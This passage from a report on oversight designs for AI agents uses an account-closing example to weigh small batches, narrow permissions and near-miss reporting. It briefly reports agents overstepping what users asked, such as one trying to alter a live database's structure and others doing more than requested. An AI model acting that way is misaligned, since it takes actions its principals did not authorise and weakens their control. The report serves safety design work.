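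The account-closing company could use a similar check. Customers who have left should hardly ever phone, so someone could count recent calls from customers on the closure list. The count would be close to zero if the definition was sound, but far higher with 1,600 phone customers on the list.

Passi and Singh's case studies all come from one laboratory team, so they show how supervision can fail but not how often. Passi and Singh also expect more reliable agents to be harder to supervise, because people grow complacent when the work is nearly always right.

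### Small batches and narrow permissions

Suppose the company lets the agent close 100 accounts, chosen at random from the 8,000, and then pauses. About 20 will belong to phone customers, and the number will nearly always be between 12 and 28. At the earlier estimate of $50 per wrong closure, the company risks about $1,000 instead of $80,000.

The errors are now in the batch, but somebody still has to recognise them.

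| What the company does after the first 100 closures | What it finds |
|---|---|
| Compares them with the activity field | No errors |
| Waits an hour for complaints | Probably nothing |
| Waits a week for complaints | About five calls, if each of the 20 customers phones once a month |
| Searches the phone records | About 20 wrong closures |

A company that compared the batch with the activity field would become more confident and release the other 7,900. Waiting a week works better, provided the calls reach the manager. If phone staff reopen the five accounts without telling her, she will see no sign of a problem and continue.

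The batch must also resemble the rest of the list. If the agent starts with customers who opened their accounts online, the batch may include few who prefer the phone. A batch is also likely to miss rare errors. If a rule harms one customer in 1,000, a batch of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.10). Applying the rule to the full list would harm about eight people, which is tolerable if they receive a pointless letter but not if they lose a medical record.

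Batches protect people best when staff can undo the agent's actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes systems that sort actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can reverse them. Some actions go ahead automatically, some are forbidden, and a person decides the rest. The scheme fails if someone puts an action in the wrong group. For example, closing an account may look reversible, but staff may be unable to restore it fully if another agent responds by erasing the customer's file.

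Narrow permissions can enforce the batch size. If the agent's credential allows only 100 suspensions a day, the agent cannot make 8,000 in an hour, even if an instruction is wrong or a manager is impatient. Surapani and colleagues find few documented deployments in which people can reliably trace every important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards.

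*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes agents with narrow permissions in a system for running scientific computing jobs. By default, the agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They need confirmation to submit a job or to write anywhere else in the user's home folder, partly because a write there could change their own permissions. This limits what a flawed instruction can affect, but the user still has to notice that a job is wrong before confirming it.

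Users often remove such limits. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission requests or told the agent not to ask again about system commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. Limits on access also do not specify what the agent should do within them. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed inside the folders they were given access to but did more than the participants had asked.

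Narrow permissions limit an agent's authority to what its task requires. Working in small batches can expose a wrong rule, an omitted common case or an outdated premise. Published measurements of how often either design catches a flawed instruction to an agent are hard to find, so the argument for them rests on the arithmetic and on the damage in cases such as PocketOS, where one token gave far too much access.

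### Near-miss reporting

Pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States can report close calls to a NASA programme that removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. This gives people a reason to report mistakes that did no harm and that nobody else would have noticed.

In *Safety-III*, Leveson attributes a "spectacular" fall in aviation accidents to a systems approach, which includes learning from incidents as well as preventing them. Aviation changed in many ways over the same period, so we cannot tell from the fall how much near-miss reports contributed.

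Leveson also explains why organisations need reports even when nothing seems wrong. After a long time without losses, people tend to believe that a risk has fallen, although only their perception has changed. For years, the activity field had caused nothing worse than reminders to people who didn't need them, so it looked safe to use for something more important.

Each of those reminders was a near miss. If the 1,600 phone customers each received one a year and one in 100 mentioned it on the phone, the staff would hear 16 remarks a year, probably spread among several people, and each would sound trivial. If the staff recorded the remarks in one place, someone preparing to reuse the field could search that record and find that the field had been misclassifying customers for years.

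AI companies have started to keep similar records. Anthropic has an internal log of agents' misbehaviour, which includes an agent that tried to change the structure of a live database. The company used examples from internal use to design and test its automatic check. But the log covers agents that did something their users had not intended, so nobody would have a reason to add an agent that closed 8,000 accounts exactly as instructed.

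Passi and Singh recommend that organisations decide in advance what counts as an incident and include results reached by unsound methods, even if no security breach occurred. The account-closing company could ask staff to report any case where the system followed its rule but treated the customer wrongly. Such reports are most useful for catching old definitions, outdated premises and missing cases, which cause minor errors before they do serious harm. They reveal little about a new instruction and give no warning if the first error is disastrous.

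Someone with the power to act also has to read the reports. Knight Capital's staff generally did not read their warning emails, and the Australian government kept Robodebt running for years after hearing about its errors.

### Matching designs to flaws

A company could adopt all six designs and still close the phone customers' accounts if every check relied on the activity field. The ratings in the table, which are judgements rather than measurements, therefore assume that at least one person or system involved has information from outside the instruction.

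| Design | Wrong rule | Missing case | Outdated premise | Permissions too wide | Conflicting instructions | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Likely to catch | Likely | Only if repeated | Likely | Likely | Other industries |
| Plan approval | Possible | Possible, if the plan shows who is affected | Possible | Unlikely | Possible | AI deployments, plus an experiment with paid testers |
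| Independent review | Possible | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Likely | AI experiments |
| Authority to stop | Once harm is visible | Once harm is visible | Once harm is visible | Once the agent misuses them | Once harm is visible | Other industries for human stops, AI deployments and experiments for automatic ones |
| Small batches and narrow permissions | Likely | Likely if common, unlikely if rare | Likely | Likely to contain | Possible | AI deployments for how people use permissions, arithmetic for batches |
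| Near-miss reporting | Likely if old, unlikely if new | Possible | Likely | Possible | Possible | Other industries, plus one AI company's incident log |
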